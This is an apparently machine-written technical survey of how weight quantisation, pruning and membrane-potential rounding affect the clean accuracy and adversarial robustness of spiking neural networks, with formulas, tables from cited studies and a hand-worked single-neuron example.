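# Adversarial Robustness of Quantised and Pruned Spiking Neural Networks

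## Spiking networks, compression and adversarial inputs

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose neurons accumulate input over time and send a binary pulse, called a spike, when the accumulated value crosses a threshold. Neurons in a conventional network (ANN) pass real numbers to one another instead. SNNs attract interest largely because they use little energy, especially on neuromorphic chips, which are processors designed around sending spikes. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) lists nerve implants, drones and monitoring strain in buildings among the applications.

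These devices have little memory, so designers usually compress the network before deploying it. Quantisation stores each weight in a small number of bits, and pruning deletes connections. Either step changes the function the network computes and may reduce its accuracy, a loss researchers have often measured. Compression may also change how easily an attacker can fool the network with an adversarial input, which contains small changes deliberately chosen to produce a wrong answer. Few researchers have tested this directly in spiking networks.

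### The spiking neuron

The usual building block is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It works in discrete time steps. The network processes one image for T time steps, often between 4 and 10, and its answer is the class whose output neuron has spiked most or accumulated the most input by the end. At every time step each neuron goes through an update, a decision whether to spike, and a reset. In the form that Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, use, with slightly different symbols, these are:

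Update: u[t] = λ·v[t−1] + Σⱼ wⱼ·sⱼ[t]

Spike: s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Reset: v[t] = u[t]·(1 − s[t])

Here v is the membrane potential, the running total that the neuron carries from one time step to the next, and u is its value before the reset. The leak factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old total is kept. The weight of the connection from input neuron j is wⱼ, sⱼ[t] is 1 if that neuron spiked at time t, and θ is the firing threshold. With λ = 1 there is no leak and the model is the plain integrate-and-fire neuron, which is common on low-power hardware because it avoids multiplying by λ.

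With λ = 0.9, θ = 1 and a single input that spikes at every time step through a weight of 0.5, the potential goes to 0.5, then to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95, then to 1.355, which crosses the threshold, so the neuron spikes at step 3. The reset above is a hard reset, which sets the potential to zero, so the next spike comes at step 6. A soft reset instead subtracts the threshold, which leaves 0.355, and the neuron spikes again at step 5. Eshraghian and colleagues found that variants of the soft reset can give better accuracy, and they regard the reason as an open question.

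The energy argument for SNNs depends on the sum in the update equation. Each term in a conventional network is a product of two real numbers, but in an SNN sⱼ is 0 or 1, so wⱼ·sⱼ is either wⱼ or 0. The hardware only has to fetch and add the weights of the inputs that spiked. An addition uses much less energy than a multiplication followed by an addition, and a silent input requires no addition, so the saving depends on spikes being rare. Because sⱼ is binary, the signals between neurons already occupy a single bit, which leaves the weights as the main thing to compress.

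### Direct and rate coding

Rate coding and direct coding are two ways to convert a photograph's pixel values into spikes. In rate coding, a random generator turns each pixel into a train of spikes, with brighter pixels producing more frequent spikes. In direct coding, the network's first layer receives the same pixel values at every time step and converts them into spikes.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Rate Coding or Direct Coding*, compared the two methods on the same architectures. Direct coding was generally more accurate, but the gap narrowed as the number of time steps grew. They attribute the advantage to the first layer, because training can adjust its weights to give the most useful input. Rate coding's lower resolution presumably contributes too, since a pixel that can spike at most once in each of 10 time steps has only 11 possible spike counts, compared with 256 brightness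 levels in an ordinary image file.

Direct coding reduces the energy saving because the first layer has to multiply real-valued pixels by weights. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Kim and colleagues estimated the energy per image as equivalent to 42.2 million 16-bit multiply-and-add operations with direct coding and 27.3 million with rate coding. Direct coding is still the default in recent work on robustness. It also gives an attacker an easier route to the pixels (see the discussion of gradients below).

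### Storing weights in few bits

Quantisation replaces each weight by the nearest member of a small, fixed set of values. The most common scheme, according to *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025), is uniform and symmetric: the permitted values are equally spaced and centred on zero. For weights between −1 and 1 stored in b bits, the spacing, or step, is

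Δ = 1/(2^(b−1) − 1)

and the stored weight is Δ times the whole number nearest to w/Δ. For weights on another scale the 1 in the numerator becomes the largest absolute value in the layer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, work through a 4-bit layer whose largest weight is 1. The step is 1/7, and a weight of 0.8 becomes 6/7, or about 0.857.

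The table follows the weight 0.62 through three widths.

| Bits | Step | Permitted values | 0.62 becomes | Error | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1/127 | 255 | 79/127 ≈ 0.622 | +0.002 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 15 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | −0.049 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | +0.380 | 0.500 |

At 8 bits the rounding error is about a third of one per cent of the weight. At 2 bits it is 61 per cent, and the only values left are −1, 0 and 1. Every weight smaller in size than 0.5 becomes zero, so two-bit rounding also prunes the network. The formula fails at one bit because it would divide by zero; one-bit networks usually keep only the sign of each weight. These errors give reason to expect little change in robustness at 8 bits and to look for changes at lower precision, but their size does not show whether rounding helps or hinders an attacker.

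When the weights are rounded also matters. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished network, sometimes with a short calibration of the step size. Quantisation-aware training rounds them during training, so that the network adapts to the rounding. It usually keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, uses rounded values whenever the network processes an example, and applies the correction to the full-precision copy. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning. The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating the slope as one.

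*A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) says that rounding can move the weights away from the point where training had converged, and that recovering accuracy at low precision may take several hundred more passes through the data. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) recommends trying post-training methods first, since they are quick and need no labelled data, but warns that they may fail when activations, the signals between neurons, have 4 bits or fewer. This warning applies only loosely to SNNs, because their activations have one bit by design. An SNN trained directly with spikes has adapted to one-bit activations from the start, but low-precision weights are a separate disturbance.

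### Removing connections

Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask of zeros and ones. Sparsity is the share of weights that end up at zero. The simplest rule ranks the weights by absolute size and removes the smallest. For example, pruning the weights 0.62, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.41 to 50 per cent sparsity keeps 0.62 and −0.41. Training then usually continues on the remaining weights to recover some accuracy.

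Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight, which leaves gaps scattered through the matrix. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or filters, which leaves a smaller matrix without gaps. Ordinary hardware can exploit the smaller matrix directly, whereas scattered zeros save memory only if the device also stores the positions of the surviving weights. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, chose unstructured pruning because all the existing methods that take robustness into account are unstructured. They also point out that selecting weights for deletion by size takes no account of robustness. A small weight may matter little for clean images and still matter under attack, or the reverse.

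### Adversarial inputs

An attacker starts from an input x with the correct label y and looks for a nearby input x′ that the network misclassifies. "Nearby" usually means that no input value changes by more than a perturbation limit ε. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) notes that ε for images is typically a whole multiple of 1/255, which is one brightness level when pixels run from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, a common choice, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the full range.

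Event cameras record changes in brightness as spikes, so attacks on their data need different limits. In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker move existing spikes in time but not add or remove any, and they cap the shift of each spike, the total delay and the number of spikes moved. Robust accuracy measured under these limits is not comparable with robust accuracy at a given ε.

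Within the limit, the attacker wants to make the loss L as large as possible, L being the quantity that training makes small. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size in that direction:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

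xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))]

The operator Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit. Schmolli and colleagues use 10 steps with α = 2.5·ε/10, or two brightness levels per step at ε = 8/255. PGD is normally the stronger attack because the gradient at x may not predict the loss well further away.

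Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that ε, because a better attack can lower it.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, so the attacker needs the target's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates altered inputs using a different network, and these may also fool the target. Transfer attacks are a realistic danger for compressed networks because the full-precision original may be public even when the compressed copy is inside a device. Query-based attacks need only the target's outputs. The Square Attack, for instance, tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. Schmolli and colleagues regard it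 as the fairer way to compare SNNs and ANNs, since it runs identically on both and uses no gradients.

Zhang and colleagues study bit flips that corrupt the weights in memory, which is a different threat from altered inputs.

### Gradients through a spike

White-box attacks on SNNs have a difficulty that attacks on conventional networks mostly lack. The spike function jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Its derivative is therefore zero except at the jump, where it does not exist, and since the gradient of the loss is a product of such derivatives, it vanishes on the way back to the input. Training runs into the same obstacle. The usual remedy, to which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, provide an introduction, is a surrogate gradient: the network still sends hard binary spikes, but the gradient calculation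 uses a smooth or gently sloping stand-in. Kim and colleagues use a triangle,

∂s/∂u ≈ max{0, 1 − |u − θ|/θ}

which equals 1 when the membrane potential is exactly at the threshold and falls to zero when the potential is at 0 or at twice the threshold. Outside that range the neuron passes no gradient.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, show that a narrow, sharp surrogate curve follows the true spike function more closely but drops towards zero sooner, so fewer neurons contribute to the gradient. A wide curve lets more neurons contribute but makes the gradient's direction less accurate. The attacker can use a different curve from the one used in training. The attack in *Attacking the Spike* (2022) changes only the surrogate and leaves the network's ordinary operation unchanged. Across seven surrogates,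 the choice greatly affected how often the attack succeeded, and the worst one differed between experiments.

A weak attack of this sort makes a network look robust when it is not. This is called gradient masking, and it happens when the attacker's gradients are uninformative. For example, Kim and colleagues found that rate-coded networks were up to about 20 per cent more accurate under attack than directly coded ones. Their explanation is that the random spike generator has no derivative, so the attacker has to approximate the gradient, which weakens the attack. This leaves open how the same networks would fare against a better attack.

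Wang and colleagues report a more extreme case in a network of parallel spiking neurons, a variant without the usual reset, that had been trained to resist attacks. With the surrogate gradient from training, the attack succeeded on 78.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Adapting the sharpness of the surrogate's curve to each neuron, time step and image raised this to 98.6 per cent. Özdenizci and Legenstein had earlier addressed the same problem by running each attack with several surrogates and counting the network as fooled if any of them worked.

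Compression could plausibly make gradient masking worse. Rounding and pruning change each neuron's summed input, and therefore how far its membrane potential is from the threshold. If this moves potentials to where the surrogate function is nearly flat, the gradient shrinks and a standard attack weakens, even if the network is no more robust. A rise in robust accuracy after compression therefore needs confirmation from attacks that use other surrogates or no gradients.

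The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs in place of clean ones or alongside them. In its standard form it looks for weights W that solve

min over W of the average of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(f_W(x′), y) ]

where f_W is the network with weights W. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the designer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so FGSM or a few steps of PGD stand in for it. For SNNs this is expensive, because every attack step has to carry gradients back through all T time steps. Wang and colleagues add that current practice, 5 to 10 steps of PGD with the surrogate gradient from training, is far from optimal and seriously weakens the defence. For a compressed network there is the further question of order. Weights that adversarial training has chosen with care will move when a designer rounds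 them afterwards, and the network may or may not get another round of training on attacked inputs.

### What counts as a loss of robustness

A designer can measure an SNN's clean and robust accuracy before and after compression, using the same attack and the same ε. If robust accuracy falls only as far as clean accuracy does, compression has made the network worse in general but no easier to attack on the inputs it still gets right. If robust accuracy falls further, the network has lost robustness. Robust accuracy may also rise. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports SNNs in which sparser gradients went with lower clean accuracy and stronger robustness, and attributes this partly to weaker gradient signals for the attacker. Because weak gradients can hide vulnerabilities, such a result needs the checks described above.

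Robust accuracy alone cannot separate these cases. Retained robustness, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, separates them better. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Invented network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Compressed, A | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Compressed, B | 88% | 33% | 0.375 |
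| Compressed, C | 80% | 48% | 0.60 |
| Compressed, D | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

Network A has lost five points of robust accuracy, but the attacker still defeats half of the inputs that the network classifies correctly, as before. Network B has kept nearly all its clean accuracy and would pass an ordinary quality test, yet the attacker now defeats five in eight of the inputs that the network classifies correctly. Network C has improved on both measures, robust accuracy and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. These measures can also move in opposite directions. A network with 60 per cent clean and 42 per cent robust accuracy has a ratio of 0.70, well above the original's, but it classifies fewer attacked images correctly than the original does.

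Network D shows why the ratio is not enough on its own. It gives the same answer to every image, so it is right 10 per cent of the time on a test with ten equally common classes, and no attack can change its answer. Its retained robustness is therefore perfect, even though the network is useless. Severe compression pushes networks in this direction, so a high ratio at 2 bits or 99 per cent sparsity means little without the clean accuracy.

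## A gesture-recognition network: how few bits before accuracy falls

Event cameras produce spikes, so recognising gestures in their recordings is a natural task for an SNN. In *The Hardware Impact of Quantization and Pruning for Weights*, Schaefer, Taheri and colleagues (2023) compressed an accurate gesture-recognition network in stages to find out where accuracy starts to fall, and whether fewer bits or fewer connections save more energy.

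The network begins with a stack of convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels and 128 output channels. Attention blocks then give some time steps and channels more weight than others, and fully connected layers produce the answer by spike count. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire with a hard reset.

In every experiment, Schaefer and colleagues started from trained full-precision weights and fine-tuned them for 50 passes through the data. For quantisation, they rounded the weights during fine-tuning to 8, 6, 4 or 3 bits, or to just three values (ternary weights). Their quantiser clips and rounds much like the one in the previous section, but training also adjusts its scale so that the permitted values fit the weights. They did not quantise the membrane potentials. For pruning, they removed the smallest weights across the whole network, with sparsity targets from 75 to 97.5 per cent, and used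 a mask to keep the removed weights at zero.

With 8-bit weights, the network classified 97.57 per cent of the test gestures correctly, and reducing the weight precision, even to ternary, did not lower its accuracy. Pruning alone did not lower accuracy until sparsity exceeded 80 per cent.

The experiment started from an 8-bit network, so it does not show how going from full precision to 8 bits affected accuracy. According to Putra and Shafique (2021), in *Q-SpiNN*, the DVS Gesture dataset has 1,342 recordings of 29 people. The usual split reserves six of those people, or roughly 280 recordings, for testing. Each recording therefore accounts for about a third of a percentage point of accuracy, and a small loss could go unnoticed. Schaefer and colleagues did not attack any version of the network, so the ternary network could be either more or less fragile than the 8-bit one, even with the same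 clean accuracy.

### Why three values beat 80 per cent sparsity on energy

The network pruned to 80 per cent needed 45 per cent more energy than the ternary one. This figure comes from a model of an accelerator, calibrated to a commercial 28-nanometre process, and not from a measured chip. The accelerator is a grid of small processing elements without multipliers, each with its own memory for input spikes, weights, membrane potentials and thresholds.

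The result is a little surprising because rounding set only 67.9 per cent of the ternary network's weights to zero, against 80 per cent in the pruned network. But the ternary network's remaining weights take less space, and the chip can fetch them with very little traffic to main memory. Sparse storage also requires the chip to fetch the positions of the nonzero weights, which uses a significant amount of energy in an 8-bit sparse network. For networks that were only quantised, Schaefer and colleagues found that it was better to ignore the zeros at 8 and 6 bits. The crossover was at 4 bits, and sparse storage was clearly better at 3 bits and below.

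The location of the zeros also seems to matter. Ternary rounding left more zeros than pruning did in the first layer, the last layer and the attention blocks, and the paper suggests that this accounts for part of the saving.

They then combined pruning and rounding in two ways. In the cumulative version, they pruned first and began rounding halfway through fine-tuning. In the joint version, they did both from the start. When accuracy had to stay at the original level, neither version improved on ternary weights. A network with 3-bit weights and 80 per cent sparsity kept its accuracy but took up more space than the ternary one. Presumably both methods remove the same weights, since coarse rounding already sets the small ones to zero. When some loss of accuracy was acceptable, the combinations gave the best accuracy for a given amount of energy, although the cumulative networks lost this advantage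 once the measure also counted delay.

### Two bits on photographs

A single gesture task provides limited evidence. In *QP-SNNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested low precision on a wider range of images. They trained SNNs with 8-, 4- and 2-bit weights and used structured pruning to remove convolutional kernels. To choose the kernels, they averaged each kernel's spike output over time and counted the singular values of the resulting map that were not close to zero. This count roughly measures how many independent patterns the map contains, and they removed kernels with low counts first.

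The table gives clean accuracy at each width for the larger of the reported network sizes. DVS-CIFAR10 is an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Network | Time steps | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 2 | 95.12% | 95.41% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 2 | 75.29% | 75.77% | 75.13% |
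| TinyImageNet | VGG-16 | 4 | 53.32% | 53.11% | 53.07% |
| DVS-CIFAR10 | VGGSNN | 10 | 82.10% | 81.80% | 81.30% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 4 | 61.36% | 58.06% | not given |

On the first four tests, going from 8 bits to 2 lowers accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, going from 8 to 4 lowers it by 3.3 points, so a bit width that barely affects accuracy on small images may reduce it more on large ones.

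Pruning did more damage than rounding. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-20, accuracy was 79.16 per cent with quantisation alone and fell to 73.89 per cent when structured pruning was added. The rounding method also mattered more after pruning. Wei and colleagues compared ordinary uniform rounding with a version that first rescales the weights to fill the available range. Rescaling raised accuracy by 0.63 points without pruning and by 4.24 points with pruning by an older criterion. A pruned network has less spare capacity to absorb bad rounding, which is a reason to test the robustness of the combination directly rather than infer it from each method alone.

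SNNs can also be compressed by reducing the number of time steps. In *Spatio-Temporal Pruning and Quantization for Low-latency Spiking Neural Networks*, Chowdhury, Garg and Roy (2021) pruned rate-coded networks to about a tenth or less of their parameters, then removed time steps one at a time, retraining briefly after each removal. Finally, they clustered the trained weights in each layer and gave all weights in a cluster the same value, with no further training.

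| Stage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time steps | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.1% | 100 | 68.1% | 125 |
| Connections pruned | 90.02% | 100 | 68.0% | 125 |
| Time steps also reduced | 89.04% | 25 | 66.4% | 30 |
| Weights also at 5 bits | 88.6% | 25 | 66.2% | 30 |

Cutting the time steps reduced accuracy more than quantising to 5 bits did. At 2 bits the drop was large, and at 1 bit the networks failed altogether. Before quantisation, the networks with fewer time steps used 5.5 and 7.7 times less energy for computation than the original SNNs, because they sent far fewer spikes. This estimate excludes memory access, where ternary weights made their largest savings in the gesture network.

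Chowdhury and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the images. The pruned, shortened networks were on average 1.3 and 4.3 per cent more robust to it than the originals. Random noise does not test resistance to an attacker, who would choose changes that raise the loss.

### Where a threshold at 8 bits comes from

None of this fits the claim that SNNs lose accuracy below 8 bits. The closest match is Putra and Shafique's *Q-SpiNN*, which tested two networks. The first recognises handwritten digits from MNIST with a single layer of 400 neurons. It learns by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which adjusts each connection according to the relative timing of the spikes at its two ends and needs no labels. The second recognises the same gestures as Schaefer and colleagues' network, but has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, each trained on its own error signal.

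Putra and Shafique tested three rules for rounding the weights, both during and after training. With the neurons kept at full precision, the best accuracy at each bit width was as follows.

| Weight bits | MNIST | DVS Gesture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 (floating point) | 87.20% | 96.18% |
| 16 | 86.67% | 95.14% |
| 14 | 86.66% | 95.14% |
| 12 | 86.52% | 91.18% |
| 10 | 86.56% | 87.14% |
| 8 | 86.27% | 82.75% |
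| 6 | 76.66% | 78.14% |

On MNIST, accuracy falls sharply just below 8 bits, whether the rounding happens after training or during it. On gestures, accuracy starts to fall at 12 bits and is already down more than 13 points at 8 bits. So even within *Q-SpiNN*, 8 bits is a threshold for only one of the two networks.

Putra and Shafique attribute the early decline to the task, since the network has to combine information from many frames to recognise a gesture. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Schaefer and colleagues used the same dataset and lost no accuracy when they limited each weight to three values. The two studies also differ in architecture, training method and how the quantiser allocates bits.

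*Q-SpiNN* uses a fixed-point format with one bit for the sign, one for the whole-number part and the rest for the fraction. This format covers −2 to almost 2 whatever the weights, but the MNIST weights lay between 0 and 0.7. With 6 bits the step is 1/16, so only 12 of the 64 available values (0 to 11/16) fall in that range. With 8 bits the step is 1/64, and about 45 values do. Going from 8 bits to 6 therefore cuts the number of usable values from about 45 to 12, and a quantiser fitted to the weights could supply 12 values with 4 bits.

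Wei and colleagues found the same waste in ordinary rounding, their starting point. At 8 bits, over the range from −1 to 1, it used between 14 and 32 per cent of the 256 values, because nearly all the weights were close to zero. At 2 bits, the only available values are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so a layer whose weights all lie within 0.14 of zero keeps only their signs. Their rescaling corrects this. The meaning of "2-bit" also varies between papers, since these four values do not include zero, while the 2-bit scheme in the previous section rounds every small weight to zero.

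Wasted values are only part of the explanation, since 12 is still a good deal more than three. The neurons' settings also matter. In *lpSpikeCon*, Putra and Shafique (2022) trained a 400-neuron STDP network on the ten digits one after another, rounding its weights as it learned. With 8-bit weights, only the digit 9 ended at 20 per cent accuracy or below. With 4-bit weights, the digits 6, 7, 8 and 9 all did. They then lowered the firing threshold and made the weights decay faster, and report that the 4-bit network matched the 32-bit baseline.

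An older experiment on the same task went further, reducing the weights to two values. Rathi, Panda and Roy (2017), in *STDP Based Pruning of Connections and Weight Quantization in Spiking Neural Networks*, repeatedly deleted weak connections during STDP training and set all the surviving weights to their average, leaving only zero and that average. They report 90.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST for the compressed network, about the same as the uncompressed one, with an estimated 3.1 times less energy. The sharp accuracy drop in *Q-SpiNN* is therefore not inherent to STDP or to MNIST either.

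### Rounding a finished network

The networks that stay accurate at 2 bits or with ternary weights could adapt to rounding during training. Networks quantised only after training do much worse at the same bit width. *SpikeQ* (Sun, Duan et al., 2026) compares several post-training methods on SNNs with four time steps. The table shows two of them, plain rounding to the nearest value and GPTQ, which uses a few sample images and compensates for rounding errors as it quantises the weights.

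| Test and network | Full precision | 4 bits, plain | 4 bits, GPTQ | 2 bits, plain | 2 bits, GPTQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.60% | 92.25% | 92.09% | 17.59% | 89.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 73.78% | 70.97% | 71.48% | 1.00% | 50.49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.89% | 36.21% | 61.59% | 0.10% | 13.90% |
| ImageNet, spiking transformer | 72.04% | 40.79% | 68.65% | 0.12% | 4.42% |

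Plain rounding to 4 bits barely lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 but severely lowers it on ImageNet, where GPTQ recovers most of the loss. At 2 bits, plain rounding leaves the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks at about chance accuracy. The networks differ from those of Wei and colleagues, so the comparison is loose, but the gap on CIFAR-10 between 17.59 per cent here and 95.06 per cent with 2-bit training is probably too large to be caused by architecture.

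Smaller studies put the limit at different bit widths. *SpinAPS* (2020) reports that 5 bits were enough on two benchmarks for a probabilistic SNN rounded after training. In *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015), which used rounding during training, the error on MNIST rose from 5.2 per cent with 4-bit weights to 7.8 per cent with 2-bit weights. *Integer-State Dynamics of Quantized Spiking Neural Networks for Efficient Hardware Acceleration* (2026) examined spiking activity rather than accuracy, and found that simulated networks went from nearly silent to steadily active at around 3 to 4 bits. Training time can also affect comparisons between bit widths. In *SNN4Agents* (2024), 10-bit networks needed about 40 passes through the data to approach the 80 per cent accuracy that other widths reached in 20.

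The 8-bit threshold came from one fixed-point format and one set of neuron settings on MNIST, so it does not apply to SNNs in general. The bit width at which accuracy falls depends on whether the network was trained with rounding, how well the permitted values fit the weights, and how hard the task is. The kind of task may matter as much as its difficulty. Schaefer and colleagues cite an earlier result in which one-bit weights reduced accuracy by 0.69 per cent on DVS Gesture but by 16.16 per cent on spoken digits, where the timing of spikes carries more of the information. A loss of robustness measured at, say, 4 bits is therefore weak evidence about 4-bit SNNs in general unless the same network, quantised in the same way, has kept its clean accuracy.

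### The membrane potential is a separate number

Most of the bit widths above apply only to the weights. The chip also has to store the membrane potentials, and a network described as "4-bit" may still keep them at 32 bits.

Rounding the potentials can do more harm than rounding the weights. In *PTQ4SNN*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to round the weights of a spiking transformer to 4 bits, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 75.90 to 74.11 per cent. When they also rounded the membrane potentials to 4 bits, using the same step size as for the weights, accuracy fell to 5.34 per cent. Potentials often cover a wider range than weights, so many were clipped to the largest permitted value. Choosing a suitable step size for each channel, and giving sensitive channels more bits within an average of 4, brought accuracy back to 75.16 per cent. A convolutional network lost less accuracy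 with the shared step size, falling from 61.33 to 56.85 per cent.

The *Q-SpiNN* result seems to point the other way only if the bits before the point are ignored. Putra and Shafique cut the membrane potential of the MNIST network to 4 bits after the point without losing accuracy, but the potential ranged from about −887 to 1,250 millivolts. That range takes 11 bits before the point and one for the sign, so the test used 16 bits in total, which is not low precision.

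The timing of the rounding also matters. Many methods round the potential after the reset, so the exact value determines whether the neuron spikes. Sun and colleagues point out that neuromorphic chips, including Loihi and Speck, compare the threshold with the stored potential, which is already rounded. With a threshold of 1 and permitted values of 0, 0.5 and 1, a potential of 0.8 rounds up to 1 and the neuron spikes, although it would not at full precision. They put the threshold halfway between two permitted values, such as 0.75 and 1.25, so that 0.8 rounds down to 0.75 and the neuron does not spike. With 4-bit weights and potentials, their networks lost at most 2.59 points of accuracy and used an estimated 6.4 to 6.9 times less energy.

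### What the hardware demands

Some devices limit the precision a designer can choose. In a resistive crossbar, each weight is the conductance of a physical component, which may have only a few distinct levels. Rathi and colleagues designed their two-valued network for such hardware, where a single fixed resistor can represent each surviving connection. Chowdhury and colleagues mention networks with ternary weights that ran on TrueNorth, an IBM neuromorphic chip. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* describes 4 bits as a recognised sweet spot for hardware. In a digital accelerator like the one Schaefer and colleagues modelled, the reason to go below 8 bits is to save energy and memory, so a designer concerned about robustness could keep the extra bits.

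### Flipped spikes

A rounding error in an SNN reaches the next layer only if it adds or removes a spike. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters by injecting errors into a full-precision network on CIFAR-100. In one version, they added 0.2 times the threshold to every neuron's input at each time step. In another, they alternately added and subtracted the same amount. The constant error builds up in the membrane potential, while the alternating one largely cancels. The constant error lowered accuracy far more, although both have the same mean squared error. Across all the injected errors, accuracy fell as the share of flipped spikes rose, with a rank correlation of −0.99.

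A rounding error that is harmless in a neuron far from its threshold can therefore change whether a neuron close to its threshold fires. Clean accuracy reflects how often this happens on ordinary images, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause it.

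## A single neuron: how rounding and pruning change the perturbation needed

Compression can make even a three-input neuron harder to attack, easier to attack, or wrong without any attack, and a neuron this small can be worked out by hand. The example neuron is in the first layer of a directly coded SNN, so its inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. Its membrane potential starts at zero, and at the first time step it fires if the weighted sum w·x = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ reaches the threshold θ.

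An attacker who changes input j by δⱼ changes the sum by Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ. If no δⱼ may exceed ε in size, the biggest increase comes from moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε·Σⱼ|wⱼ|. Moving every input the other way subtracts the same amount. The neuron's output changes once this covers the distance to the threshold, so the smallest sufficient perturbation is

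ε* = |θ − w·x| / Σⱼ|wⱼ|

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same ratio for linear classifiers in general. Silencing a firing neuron takes slightly more than ε*, because the neuron still fires when the sum equals the threshold. The formula also ignores that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but this doesn't affect the example below.

The numerator is the neuron's gap to its threshold, and the denominator is its sensitivity to the input. Compression can change both. Small weights do not by themselves protect the neuron, because halving every weight and the threshold together leaves ε* unchanged.

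### A constructed example

The numbers are invented. The weights are w = (0.62, −0.35, 0.20), the inputs are x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.6), and the quantiser is the symmetric one from the first section, with a range from −1 to 1. The last three columns give ε* for three thresholds. "Changed" means that compression alone has altered whether the neuron fires.

| Version | Weights | Input sum | Sum of absolute weights | ε* at θ = 0.35 | ε* at θ = 0.41 | ε* at θ = 0.45 |
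| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 0.62, −0.35, 0.20 | 0.441 | 1.170 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 8 bits | 0.622, −0.346, 0.197 | 0.443 | 1.165 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| 4 bits | 0.571, −0.286, 0.143 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.050 | changed | 0.050 |
| 2 bits | 1, 0, 0 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.390 | changed |
| Smallest weight pruned | 0.62, −0.35, 0 | 0.321 | 0.970 | changed | changed | 0.133 |

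Rounding to 4 bits lowers the sum from 0.441 to 0.400 whatever the threshold is. With θ = 0.45 the neuron is silent and the lower sum takes it further from firing, so the attacker needs about 13 brightness levels instead of 2. With θ = 0.35 the neuron is firing and the lower sum brings it closer to stopping, so the attacker needs about 13 levels instead of 20. With θ = 0.41 the sum falls below the threshold, so rounding alone stops the neuron from firing and the attacker needs no perturbation.

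A test at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, about 0.031, would detect the gain at θ = 0.45 but miss the loss at θ = 0.35, because both versions of the θ = 0.35 neuron withstand 8/255. A test at 16/255 would detect the loss.

At 8 bits the changes are tiny in absolute terms, but the neuron with θ = 0.45 still loses about a sixth of its ε* because its gap was so small to begin with. This change is in the opposite direction from the one at 4 bits. At 2 bits the neuron just compares the first pixel with the threshold. With θ = 0.45 it now wrongly fires on an input that left the original silent, and it is very hard to attack because an attacker would have to change that pixel by 0.35 to silence it.

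Pruning always reduces the denominator, which on its own would raise ε*. Its effect on the numerator depends on what the deleted connection contributed. Here the smallest weight added 0.12 to the sum, and removing it moves the sum well away from θ = 0.45 but past both of the other thresholds.

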